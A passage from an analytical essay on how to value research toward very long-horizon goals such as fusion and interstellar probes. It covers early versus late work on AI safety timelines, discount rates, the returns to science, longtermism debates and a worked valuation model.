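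Ord allows for some early research where it helps with those other aims. It can show whether a risk is credible, or give a subject enough academic standing to attract other scientists. One commenter on his essay went further, arguing that a movement needs real research to form around, since people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it. The commenter also said that people learn things by trying to solve a problem that they can't learn by planning.

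These benefits are more reliable over 30 years than over a century. A scientist who trains today may still be working in 2056 but won't contribute directly to a solution that arrives in 2126. Her training affects that solution only if she passes something on through students, an institution or published results, and each of these can fail. Ord considers making an organisation less likely to collapse a particularly important form of self-improvement, and it matters even more over longer periods.

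Growth also has a limit. Recruitment can bring double-digit percentage growth for a while, but growth slows once most of the people who are naturally interested have joined. If a field will reach its maximum size in 40 years anyway, recruiting someone today may only help it get there slightly sooner. That adds research in the years before the field stops growing, but hardly changes how much research the field does each year after that.

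### Steps that must happen in order

Some work can't wait because later work depends on it. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth. Ord thinks deep research may also have to happen in sequence, in which case adding people at the end couldn't make up for a late start. But he is less certain of this than of his other reasons, and the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

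Star travel could involve much longer delays. Suppose engineers need a 50-year test to find out whether an engine survives in space, and everything else for the mission will be ready in 50 years. If they start the test a year late, the mission leaves a year late, however much money the field has by then. In the standard formula, a dollar saves less time as the field's budget grows, but this doesn't apply to money that starts the test earlier, because nobody can shorten the test itself.

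If everything else will take 80 years, however, the engineers could put off the test for 30 years without delaying the mission, and they would then have a better engine to test. If they start now and the design's relevance falls by 2% a year, there is only a 36% chance that anyone will still want that engine when the 50-year test ends. An analyst who argues that a step should start early because other steps must follow it therefore needs to show that the step determines the finishing date and that its result will still apply.

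### When a solution might be needed soon

Uncertainty about dates is another reason to do direct work early. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) considers problems that people must solve before some danger arrives, when nobody knows the date. If the danger arrives early, the field will have done less work by then, so an extra unit of work makes more difference.

For example, a field that does 100 units of work this year and grows by 3% a year will have done about 1,150 units in 10 years and 11,300 in 50. Under logarithmic returns, an extra unit today raises the chance of success about ten times as much if the deadline is in 10 years as if it is in 50.

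Readers of Ord's essay disagreed about this argument. One said that early workers do a larger fraction of the total work. Another replied that early workers also take the easiest gains and leave harder ones for everyone else, so the two effects cancel out. The reply is right if the deadline is known, because only the total work done by then matters. But if the danger comes in 10 years, the work others had planned for later never happens, so the effects don't cancel out. Ord later added Cotton-Barratt's point to his essay as a major reason for early work on specific risks.

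Cotton-Barratt used the idea to compare two cases in AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. In the early case, AI with roughly human-level general ability arrives within 20 years. In the late case, it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He left out arrival after more than 70 years because current work would probably matter less in that case.

His direct-work model assumes that work today doesn't affect how much work others do later. It multiplies three ratios:

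value of early-case work / value of late-case work = (p_early/p_late) × (n_early/n_late) × (r_late/r_early)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work is compared with work done shortly before AI arrives, and r is the total relevant work done by then. Uncertainty about the problem's difficulty may also differ between the two cases, but he expected this to change the ratio by at most about a factor of two, so he left it out.

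In his growth model, work attracts more work. If someone increases all the work ever done on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher for good. Under logarithmic returns, that 1% has the same value whenever AI arrives. The result then depends only on the probabilities and on h, the amount of work already done on each case, because a unit of work is a larger percentage of a smaller total:

value of early-case work / value of late-case work = (p_early/p_late) × (h_late/h_early)

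Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate these ratios.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work before AI arrives, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, late to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

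With the medians, the direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on the early case was about three times as valuable as work on the late case, even though people thought the early case much less likely. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late case was about one and a half times as valuable.

He designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He mainly concluded that the two kinds of work had similar value, within an order of magnitude or two. He also thought that late-case work did most of its good by attracting more work, and that the results weakly supported giving more attention to the early case.

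The estimates vary too widely to support a much stronger conclusion. The direct-work model gives 0.12 with the lowest figure in each relevant row of the table and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt said that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion. He also warned that a different assumption about diminishing returns could change the results substantially.

Apart from the models, he suspected that too few people prepare for unlikely early dates because they would probably look foolish afterwards. If an event has a 1% chance of coming soon and doesn't come, people will later think the chance was close to zero. Few researchers want to spend 20 years on work that will probably seem pointless in hindsight.

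### The same comparison with newer forecasts

The median probability ratio of 0.22 means that if AI arrived within 70 years of 2015, it had about an 18% chance of arriving by 2035. Expert forecasts at the time were similarly distant. In a survey of 174 experts that Ord cites, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040.

Forecasts are now much earlier. In July 2026, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. Ord remains less certain. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that we can't tell from the evidence when AI will transform the world, and *Monday AI Radar 18* reports his 80% range as 3 to 100 years. In an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he argued that it was probably a decade away.

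If the early and late cases were equally likely and the other medians stayed the same, the early case would outweigh the late one by 15 to 1 in the direct-work model and by 3 to 1 in the growth model. The early case outweighs the late one in both models whenever it is more than a third as likely. But the other medians are also from 2015, and the field has changed so much since then that repeating the comparison would require new estimates for those too.

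Forethought's more recent *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, considers scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It finds that an earlier date doesn't always make work more valuable, and that work to stop AI systems from taking control probably does the most good if the date is 2 to 10 years away. Within that range, research and policy work do more good if the date is near, while money does more if the date is further off, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a couple of years.

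The note also considers how good the future would be if the work succeeded, which Cotton-Barratt left out. It estimates that a future in which AI doesn't take over is worth 30–50% more with a date of 2035 than with 2027, mainly because a faster transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Ord in July, Ord agrees that work on early dates is more concrete and more neglected but still favours a balance between early and late dates.

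None of this strengthens the case for direct work on star travel. The argument for starting early depends on some chance that people will need the solution soon, before others have had time to work on it. If nobody can reach another star for a century, there is no such chance, because others will have a hundred years to work on the problem first.

### How other funders respond

A grant's most useful effect may be to change what others spend. It may attract more money to the field (crowding in) or lead others to give less (crowding out).

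Cotton-Barratt assumed in his short formula that neither happens, and said he would like to find data on the question. The assumption may do little harm over a few years, but even a weak yearly response can change the answer completely over a century.

Suppose an extra dollar adds one dollar to the field's total research. If other funders' responses shrink that gain by 5% a year, it falls to 60 cents after 10 years and to less than a cent after 100. If the gain instead grows by 3% a year because the research attracts more research, it is worth $1.34 after 10 years and about $19 after 100.

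The next table applies these responses to the fusion example, in which the field's budget grows by 3% a year. As before, the 100-year delay moves the whole range of possible solution dates later.

| What other funders do | Value of a dollar if a solution is possible now | Value if a solution is impossible for 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Add to the lead by 3% a year | $100 | $100 |
| Don't respond | $22 | $1.10 |
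| Reduce the lead by 5% a year | $8 | 0.2 cents |

The highest value is about 13 times the lowest if a solution is possible now, and roughly 40,000 times the lowest with a 100-year delay. The first row doesn't change because the dollar's lead grows exactly as fast as the field's budget, so the dollar always brings the solution forward by the same amount of time. This is the assumption behind Cotton-Barratt's growth model.

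The $100 overstates the value of crowding in, because the additional money comes from people who could have spent it on something else. If the grant draws $19 away from malaria research, the analyst should subtract what that money would have achieved there. The 0.2 cents leaves out what other funders achieve with the money they withdraw from fusion. An analyst who includes changes in other people's spending therefore also has to estimate the value of the other uses of that money.

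One grant also seems unlikely to keep attracting money at a constant rate for a century. The field would have to keep growing in proportion to the work already done, without running short of scientists or public interest. Cotton-Barratt thought this was probably unrealistic even for the 70 years in his comparison.

Crowding out may be more likely when a deadline is distant but visible. Forethought argues that if advanced AI takes longer to arrive, governments and philanthropists will have more time to notice the danger and fund work on it, so the world is more likely to deal with it without any particular funder's help. An early grant could still matter if it made others notice sooner. But if they were going to spend enough to solve the problem in time anyway, the grant would not change whether it was solved.

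## What is a distant solution worth today?

Even if today's research still contributes to a solution in a hundred years, its benefits won't arrive until then. Until recently, a British government analyst would have counted $100 of benefits in 2126 as about $5 today. Some of the reasons for such a large reduction apply to every kind of benefit, but others apply only to money.

### The parts of a discount rate

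Many governments start from the Ramsey formula, which takes its name from the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = δ + μg

- δ is pure time preference, the yearly percentage by which people count wellbeing for less simply because it comes later.
- g is the yearly growth in income per person.
- μ is how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. If μ is 1, a dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the income.

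At 2% growth, people in a hundred years will be about seven times as rich as we are. With μ at 1, an extra dollar will matter to them about one seventh as much.

Pure time preference is harder to justify. Ramsey thought it was ethically indefensible, since a toothache in 2126 will hurt as much as one today. The economist Kenneth Arrow defended it because, without it, each generation might have to give up an unreasonable share of its income for the many generations after it.

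Analysts often add a third part, L, for the chance that the benefit never arrives, for example because of a catastrophe. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the British finance ministry, breaks down the 3.5% rate that Britain used until recently into 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for rising incomes and 1% for catastrophe.

The next table shows how much of a benefit's value is left at this rate and at two lower ones.

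| Discount rate | After 20 years | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 96% | 82% | 55% |
| 1.5% | 74% | 23% | 1.1% |
| 3.5% | 50% | 3.2% | 0.003% |

The lowest rate gives about twice the value of the highest one after 20 years, 26 times after 100 and 17,000 times after 300.

The 1.5% in the table is the rate that Britain used for health. It leaves out the 2% for rising incomes because a year of healthy life is no less valuable to a rich person than to a poor one. An analyst who discounts years of healthy life at 3.5% instead would undervalue a cure that is a century away by a factor of seven. Freeman and Groom prefer to convert health into money and use one rate for everything. If the money value of a healthy year rises by 2% a year, the two methods give almost the same answer.

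Cotton-Barratt avoids discounting in the fusion estimate by assuming that the benefit grows with the economy. When μ is 1, that growth cancels the income part of the discount rate, but pure time preference and the chance of catastrophe remain. The next table shows the value of an extra dollar of fusion research at different values of the remaining discount rate.

| Rate that remains | Solution possible now | Solution impossible for 100 years |
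|---|---|---|
| 0% | $22 | $1.10 |
| 0.2% | $21 | 90 cents |
| 1.5% | $15 | 17 cents |
| 3.5% (the benefit never grows) | $10 | 2 cents |

The choice of rate changes the estimate by a factor of about two if a solution is possible now, and by a factor of more than 60 if it is a century away.

### Why the rate may fall with time

Nobody knows how fast the economy will grow over the next few centuries. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that this uncertainty is itself a reason to use a lower discount rate for distant years.

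Suppose the right discount rate is either 1% or 5%, with equal probability. At 1%, $100 in a hundred years is worth $37 today. At 5%, it is worth 76 cents. The average is about $19, which is what a single rate of 1.7% would give. Averaging the two rates instead would give 3%, and a value of only $5.20. After 300 years, the average value is $2.53, equivalent to a rate of 1.2%, while a 3% rate would give about one cent. The 5% case adds almost nothing to the average over such a long time, so the equivalent rate moves towards the lowest rate considered possible.

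This result depends on the rate persisting from year to year. If it switched at random between 1% and 5% every year, high and low years would balance out, and the equivalent rate would stay just below 3% however distant the solution was.

Christian Gollier, another economist, pointed out in 2004 that the same reasoning seems to give the opposite answer if you compare future values instead of present ones. A dollar that earns 1% for a hundred years grows to $2.70, and one that earns 5% grows to about $131. The average is $67, which is equivalent to earning 4.3% a year, and over longer periods this rate rises towards 5%. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010. People will be much richer in the world where investments earn 5%, so an extra dollar matters less there. Once the analyst allows for this, both calculations give a rate that falls towards the lowest one.

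Estimates differ on how far the discount rate should fall for more distant benefits. Weitzman surveyed more than 2,000 economists for *Gamma Discounting* (2001), and their preferred rates averaged about 4% but varied widely. He concluded that governments should use about 4% for the next five years, 1% for benefits 76 to 300 years away, and zero after that. Freeman and Groom found a smaller decline using British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. Only the possibility of a lasting slowdown in growth lowered the long-term rate much, by about 0.75 percentage points over a century, because ordinary fluctuations in growth were too small and too brief.

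### What governments use now

Britain has used declining discount rates since 2003. The former schedule, as HM Treasury described it before the latest review, was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Since 2018, analysts have also had to leave out costs and benefits more than 125 years away.

Freeman and Groom recommended 3%, 2.5% and 2.25% for roughly the same periods. According to the University of York (2026), the government confirmed the 3% headline rate in its November 2026 Budget and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Under the full recommended schedule, $100 received in a hundred years would be worth about $7.80 today, compared with $5.10 under the old schedule.

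The new 3% has different parts from the old 3.5%. Freeman and Groom lowered expected growth to 1.5%, raised μ to 1.25, and subtracted 0.5% because the possibility of a severe economic disaster makes reserves more valuable. These changes give 1.875%, which they rounded up to 2% after comparing it with market interest rates and other evidence. The remaining 1% is a premium for risk, because most public projects bring their largest benefits when people are already well off.

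A possible disaster can therefore raise the rate if it would destroy the benefit, or lower the rate if it would leave the benefit intact but make people poorer, because they would then need the benefit more. For projects that mainly help in a crisis, such as preparation for pandemics, Freeman and Groom recommend a rate that starts at 1.5% and falls to 0.75%. At those rates, $100 in a century is worth about $34 today, more than four times as much as for an ordinary project. Research on vaccines against unknown diseases might qualify for these rates, but research on fusion probably wouldn't.

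The old 1% for catastrophe also included an unspecified allowance for obsolescence, so an analyst who used the 3.5% rate and separately reduced the benefits for obsolescence would have counted part of that risk twice. Freeman and Groom say that the risk of obsolescence belongs in the estimate of benefits, where other people can see it.

They don't recommend any standard rate beyond 125 years, because the result is then "hypersensitive to small changes in assumptions". They recommend that analysts estimate directly how the project would change people's wellbeing. For projects that affect several generations, analysts should also show the undiscounted benefits year by year, so readers can judge whether the result is fair to later generations.

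The United States, by contrast, has moved back toward higher rates. In 2023, the White House budget office lowered its main rate for judging regulations to 2% in a revision of its guidance, *Circular A-4*. In January 2025, an executive order directed the office to bring back the 2003 version, which uses 3% and 7% and allows an additional calculation at a lower rate when a regulation affects future generations. At 7%, $100 in a hundred years is worth about 12 cents today. The British and American governments could therefore agree on every benefit of a century-long project and still disagree about its value by a factor of more than 60.

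### Davidson's estimate of research in general

*Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (Davidson 2022), Open Philanthropy's estimate of the value of research in general, uses a discount rate of 0.2%, much lower than either government's. The rate represents the chance that a major disruption, such as human extinction, prevents the benefits from arriving. Davidson gives no weight to pure time preference. He needs no separate adjustment for rising incomes because he measures benefits as percentage increases in income and assumes that a 10% increase is worth the same to anyone.

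He starts with a simplified example. The world spends $2 trillion a year on research, and productivity grows by 1% a year as a result. An extra $20 billion raises research spending by 1% for one year, so productivity grows by 1.01% that year. Everyone's income is 0.01% higher from then on. If 8 billion people benefit for 50 years, the total gain is the same as raising the incomes of 400 million people by 10% for one year. Giving the $20 billion directly to people who live on $500 a year would do the same amount of good.

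The full model counts benefits for longer than 50 years, but multiplies them by 0.7 because some people may never benefit fully from new technology, and by 0.4 because research is only one cause of productivity growth. It also multiplies them by 1.5 because higher productivity lets people buy more machines, which raises their incomes further. The $20 billion is then worth as much as a 10% increase in income for 180 million people.

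The result was 45 in Open Philanthropy's units, meaning that a dollar of research does as much good as giving $45 to people who earn $50,000 a year. A dollar given to someone who earns $500 a year scores 100, and Open Philanthropy wanted its grants in global health and wellbeing to score at least 1,000. Average research therefore scored 4.5% of that target, though Davidson expected the best projects to do much better. Davidson (2022) said in a shorter summary, *Report on Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction, even before considering what the model leaves out.

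Even with such a low discount rate, most of the benefits arrive in the first hundred years, because Davidson assumes that ideas get harder to find. Extra research now takes some of the easier ideas that later researchers would have found, so the percentage gain in income shrinks over time. In a rough check without discounting, he supposes that spending an extra 1% of national income on research for a year raises incomes by 0.5% for 15 years, 0.25% for the next 30 and 0.125% for the next 60. The gain halves at each stage but lasts twice as long, so each stage adds the same amount.

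The research is then worth 22 times as much as simply spending the money if the analyst counts 100 years of benefits, and 38 times as much if the analyst counts 500. If ideas didn't get harder to find, the figures would be 50 and 250. So whether the distant future matters in this estimate depends at least as much on how long the gain lasts as on the discount rate.

In the same rough check, a discount rate of 0.2% gives a value of about 33, and a rate of 2% gives about 13. If the benefits began a hundred years later, the values would be about 27 and 1.8. Uncertainty between these two rates is therefore tolerable when valuing ordinary research, but not when valuing a solution a century away.

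### When science also creates danger

Davidson's model leaves out any harm that research might do. Matt Clancy, an economist who led Open Philanthropy's work on innovation policy, included some of that harm in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). His main concern was that advances in biology could let someone create a pandemic far worse than any natural one.

Clancy asked what would happen if science paused for a year. Later discoveries would reach people a year late, but the dangerous period would also start a year later. He assumed that discoveries take 20 years to become useful technology and used past trends in health and income to value the benefits. He took the risks from forecasts by specialists and people with good forecasting records.

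Clancy discounts the future by 2% a year, ten times Davidson's rate. The 2% is the chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends are no longer a guide, not a judgment that future people matter less. He based it on forecasts of transformative AI, on Ord's estimates of other catastrophes, and on how often economic growth has changed course. At this rate, there is a 13% chance that past trends will still be a guide in a hundred years. After such a change, faster science might help people, harm them or make no difference, so he counts its expected effect as zero.

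The rate may now be too low. In July 2026, Metaculus forecast that the first general AI system would arrive in late 2032. Even odds of a world-changing AI system by then would imply an annual chance of about 11%. But the system in that forecast might not change the world enough to make past trends useless.

Clancy estimated that science yields benefits of about $70 per dollar spent, ignoring the chance that civilisation ends. When he included that chance, whether science was worthwhile depended on whose forecasts he used and how much he valued the distant future.

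Suppose that having science one year further ahead makes people's lives 0.5% better every year, after a 20-year lag. At a 2% discount rate, this is worth about two months of humanity's present wellbeing. Suppose the faster progress also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance that civilisation ends soon. At the same rate, the entire future is worth about 50 years of present wellbeing, so the expected loss from the added risk is only about two days. But for someone who thinks the future is worth a million years of present wellbeing, the expected loss is 100 years.

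Clancy considered whether faster science could reduce the danger enough to make up for this. Using the rate at which medicine currently reduces deaths as a guide, he found that a similar reduction in the new risks would make little difference. Faster science might not add any danger if the necessary knowledge is already available. He thought the odds of that were about even, though he isn't a biologist.

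### Reaching the future sooner

Making a discovery sooner usually gains a few years of its benefits. Some research could instead have a permanent effect, for example by preventing a catastrophe from which civilisation would never recover. That benefit could last as long as civilisation does.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the two kinds of benefit in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He supposed that people could eventually settle the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies around our own, and that each of its 10¹³ stars could support 10 billion people. Every second of delay would then mean losing about 10¹⁴ potential lives. This seems to make faster technological progress overwhelmingly important.

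Bostrom concluded instead that someone who gives equal weight to all future lives should care much more about whether humanity settles space than about when. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could hope to bring settlement forward by years or decades at most. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1% of a billion years or more, so it would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

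Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that reaching a better state sooner adds time in that state only if the date of humanity's end is fixed. If moving all progress forward by a year also brings that end forward by a year, people go through the same later history but skip a year at the present level of progress.

Suppose life is worth 1 unit a year today, rises steadily to 10 units over a thousand years, and stays there until humanity ends in year 10,000. If the end date is fixed, moving progress forward by a year adds a year worth 10 and removes one worth 1, a gain of 9. If humanity also ends a year earlier, the result is a loss of 1. The expected gain is zero when the chance of that earlier end is 90%, so in this example speeding up progress looks good if the chance is lower.

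However, progress might also make early extinction more likely. The whole future in this example is worth about 95,500 units, so raising the chance of early extinction by 0.01 percentage points would cancel the gain of 9 units.

Whether the end date is fixed depends on what ends humanity. An asteroid would arrive on the same date however fast science advances, but faster progress may bring forward the danger from a new technology. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) in the next hundred years at about one in six, and attributed nearly all of that risk to human activity. If he is right, an analyst can't assume that the end date is fixed. But this objection applies mainly to speeding up progress as a whole, since bringing forward one malaria vaccine probably has little effect on when humanity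 ends.

### Events that cancel a lasting effect

Even a change meant to last may not. Someone could prevent one catastrophe, only for another to end civilisation fifty years later. The philosopher Christian Tarsney included this possibility in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter most.

Tarsney supposes that there is a constant chance each year of an event that makes the original action irrelevant. Such an event can be bad, as when humanity dies out from another cause. It can also be good, for example if another intelligent species evolves after humans die out and builds a civilisation just as valuable. In a simplified form, his formula is:

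expected value = p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the chance that the action changes the outcome, v(t) is how much better the good outcome is in year t, and r is the yearly rate of cancelling events. If v stays the same every year, the formula becomes:

expected value = p × v / r

The change lasts 500 years on average if r is 0.2% a year, and a million years if r is one in a million.

Tarsney used deliberately cautious estimates to compare spending on preventing extinction with spending on a reliable near-term benefit. If humanity stays on Earth, preventing extinction does more good only if r is below roughly one in a hundred million a year. If humanity spreads through space at a steady speed, the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, and r only has to be below roughly one in ten thousand a year. Davidson's 0.2% and Clancy's 2% are well above both thresholds, though neither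 Davidson nor Clancy was trying to estimate r.

The thresholds are so low because Tarsney assumed a very small p. A calculation with bednets shows how p and r are related. At about $4,100 per death averted, $1 million spent on nets saves about 244 lives, or roughly 12,000 years of life if each person lives another 50 years. Suppose a lasting good outcome is worth 10 billion years of life every year, about one for each person on Earth. The next table shows how likely another $1 million project must be to secure that outcome if it is to do as much good as the nets.

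| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Average duration of the effect | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 1 in 40 million |
| 0.2% | 500 years | 1 in 400 million |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 1 in 8 billion |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 1 in 800 billion |

Even chances this small may be hard to achieve. If the world could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point for $100 billion, the average $1 million would raise it by 1 in 10 million, which is enough in every row. If the same improvement cost $100 trillion, the average $1 million would raise it by 1 in 10 billion, which is enough only in the last row. Nobody has good evidence about which cost is closer to the truth.

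Uncertainty about r works like uncertainty about the discount rate in Weitzman's argument. If there is a 99.9% chance that r is 1% and a 0.1% chance that it is one in a million, the effect lasts about 1,100 years on average, and the unlikely case accounts for about 1,000 of them. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks strong for someone who simply maximizes expected value, but may depend heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Arithmetic can't settle whether anyone should act on such probabilities.

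### Thorstad's objections and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that many people overestimate how much future there is to save. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he shows that a high risk of extinction this century can count against the conclusion commonly drawn from it, that preventing extinction is enormously valuable.

In his simplest model, each century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. Adding up the centuries that humanity can expect to survive gives:

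value of the future = v × (1 − r) / r

With Ord's risk of one in six applied to every century, the future is worth only five centuries. If an action reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before, it adds:

value of the action = f × v

Removing all risk this century would therefore be worth one century, and halving it would be worth half a century. The risk r drops out of the formula because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the future that the action protects, and these two effects cancel.

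One reply is that the risk won't stay the same. Humanity may be in a "time of perils" and become much safer after it, perhaps because it learns to control dangerous technologies or settles other planets. If the risk is one in six this century but one in a million in every later century, halving it now adds about 83,000 centuries to humanity's expected future. Thorstad accepts that a short time of perils would make reducing the risk now very valuable, but doubts there is good enough reason to expect one.

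Defenders of longtermism can answer that even a 1% chance of a short time of perils would give the work an expected value of more than 800 centuries. This is a strong reply if 1% is reasonable. But the result then comes almost entirely from a case that the analyst considers unlikely, the same weakness that Tarsney identified.

Another reply is that some work reduces the risk in many centuries at once. If it permanently halves a one-in-six risk per century, the expected length of the future grows from 5 centuries to 11. This is a large improvement, but far less than the millions of centuries in Bostrom's comparison.

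Thorstad makes three further criticisms in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2023). One is of estimates that credit an action with slightly raising humanity's chance of surviving for a billion years. Even a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long requires an average extinction risk of no more than about 1 in 700,000 per century. An action that seems to change the total risk only slightly may therefore have to reduce the risk enormously in almost every century.

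He also says that analysts often ignore background risk, the dangers that remain after an action removes one. Tarsney's r is one way to include these. Finally, analysts often assume that the future population will be as large as the available space allows, although birth rates are falling in much of the world. Defenders can fairly reply that current birth rates are weak evidence about the population in a thousand years, but that is also a reason not to assume a population of trillions.

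These objections matter much less for an estimate of a malaria vaccine that could arrive five years sooner, because most of its value would come within decades. They matter a great deal for a distant goal such as star travel, because people sometimes justify it as protection against extinction.

Suppose a civilisation confined to Earth has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending each year, and settlements around other stars would reduce that chance to 1 in a million. Research that brought the settlements forward by a year would then add about 1,000 years to the civilisation's expected length, provided that it survived long enough to build them. If the settlements only halved the chance, because some dangers could spread from one to another, the same research would add only about one year.

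## What would a model for a very long-horizon goal have to contain?

Cotton-Barratt's formula for a field with many funders already has three of the parts that a long-horizon estimate needs. It has no term for the chance that today's work has stopped being useful, or for the chance that the world has changed so much that nobody benefits from the solution. An analyst can add both:

value of an extra dollar = the sum over all years n of p(n) × B(n) / R(n) × K(n) × D(n)

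As before, p(n) is the chance of a solution in year n, B(n) is the present value of having it one year sooner, and R(n) is the field's budget in that year. K(n) is the share of today's work that is still useful in year n, and D(n) is the chance that no disruption has happened by then.

The example in this section is a small field that wants to send a probe to another star. All of its figures are invented.

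### What each part needs

The analyst first needs a definition of success that people can check. "Interstellar travel" is too vague, as were many of the old forecasts that Muehlhauser tried to score. "A probe leaves the solar system at a tenth of the speed of light" is clear enough. The probe would take about 42 years to reach the nearest star, and its first picture would take another four to come back, so an estimate that mixes up the launch and the picture would be wrong by almost half a century. The launch is the better definition because it is the event that research brings forward. When valuing an earlier launch, the analyst then has to allow for the journey and for the chance that the probe fails on the way.

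The distribution for the time to solution needs an earliest possible date, an annual chance of success after that date, and a chance that nobody ever succeeds. An analyst can estimate the earliest date from steps that can't be shortened, such as a 50-year test of an engine in space, or from a minimum cost. For example, if the probe needs at least another $1.6 billion of work, and the field spends $10 million this year and increases its budget by 3% a year, nobody can launch the probe for 60 years.

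The example gives each of the 100 years after the start date a 0.5% chance of the launch, as judged from today. These chances add up to 50%, and the other 50% covers both a later launch and none at all. Survival data instead give the chance that a problem will be solved in a given year if it is still open. In the example, that chance rises from 0.5% to about 1% by the last year, because by then the launch has already happened in about half of the possible futures.

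The analyst can use past budgets to forecast future ones, but should also check what the trend implies. At 3% annual growth, a $10 million budget becomes $59 million after 60 years and $1.1 billion after 159. Funders might instead spend much more once success looks possible. If the budget jumped to $1 billion in year 60 and then grew by 3% a year, an extra dollar today would be worth only about a seventeenth as much as on the steady trend.

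To estimate relevance loss, an analyst could take projects that eventually succeeded and measure how much of the decisive work was already 50 years old when they did. The example uses a loss of 2% a year, dividing by 1.02 for each year of waiting. For disruption it uses a risk of 0.5% a year, between Davidson's 0.2% and Clancy's 2%, which gives a 74% chance of reaching year 60 without a disruption. If the analyst's discount rate already includes the risk of catastrophe, D(n) should leave it out.

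Finally, the example assumes that launching one year sooner is worth $10 billion, whenever the launch happens. An analyst would have to say who benefits from the earlier launch and why the present value stays the same for more than a century. The example also leaves out the money that a solution would free for other uses.

### The probe, step by step

Suppose at first that a launch is possible this year and that work never loses relevance. With a budget of $10 million, an extra dollar brings a launch this year forward by about three seconds. That is worth $1,000 if the launch is certain, or $5 if it has a 0.5% chance of happening. Because the budget grows, each later year's contribution is the previous year's divided by 1.03. Over a hundred years, the contributions add up to 32.5 times the first year's, or about $163.

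If nobody can launch the probe for 60 years, the whole window moves later and every contribution shrinks by a factor of 1.03⁶⁰, or about 5.9. The dollar is then worth about $28. Relevance loss and disruption reduce that value further.

| What the estimate includes | Value of an extra dollar |
|---|---|
| Growing budgets, launch possible now | $163 |
| No chance of a launch for 60 years | $28 |
| Relevance loss of 2% a year as well | $5.30 |
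| Disruption of 0.5% a year as well | $3.60 |

If a launch were possible now, relevance loss and disruption would reduce the estimate by only about 40%, from $163 to $94. With the 60-year wait, they reduce it by 87%.

About half of the $3.60 comes from the first 13 years after the start date, even though the chance of a launch in those years is only 6.5%. The last decades of the window add little to the total. An analyst with limited time should therefore study when success becomes possible and how likely it is soon afterwards, rather than what might happen in 150 years.

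### Which inputs matter most?

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Used above | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years before a launch is possible | 60 | 30: $18 | 100: 41 cents |
| Growth of the field's budget | 3% | 1%: $18 | 5%: 85 cents |
| Relevance loss | 2% | 0.5%: $12 | 5%: 42 cents |
| Disruption | 0.5% | 0.1%: $4.90 | 2%: $1.20 |
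| Chance of a launch in the window | 50% | 90%: $6.50 | 5%: 36 cents |
| Value of one year sooner | $10 billion | $100 billion: $36 | $1 billion: 36 cents |

The estimate changes in proportion to the value of an earlier launch and to the chance of success, as it would for a problem that people could solve next year. The yearly rates matter so much because the model applies them at least 60 times before the first possible launch.

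The effect is clearest when the analyst changes budget growth, relevance loss and disruption together. If a launch is possible now, the three favourable rates give $252 and the three unfavourable ones give $45, a range a funder could work with. With a 60-year wait, the same rates give $97 and $0.04. None of these rates is absurd, and a funder who saw only the $3.60 figure would not know how wide the range was.

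### Aiming at a milestone

A funder can also pay for a milestone that might be reached much sooner and would help with the final goal. Suppose the milestone is an engine that runs at full power for a year. The engine project has a 2.5% chance of success in each of the next 20 years, with the same $10 million budget, growth and relevance loss as before. The pass-through is how much sooner the final solution comes for each year gained on the milestone. Here it is 0.1, so having the engine a year sooner brings the launch forward by about five weeks.

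A year gained on the engine is then worth a tenth of $10 billion, if the launch eventually happens. An extra dollar is worth $2.50 in the first year. Dividing by both 1.03 and 1.02 for each later year and adding up all 20 years gives $32.60. The chance that the probe is launched within its window and before any disruption is 29%, so the expected value is about $9.50.

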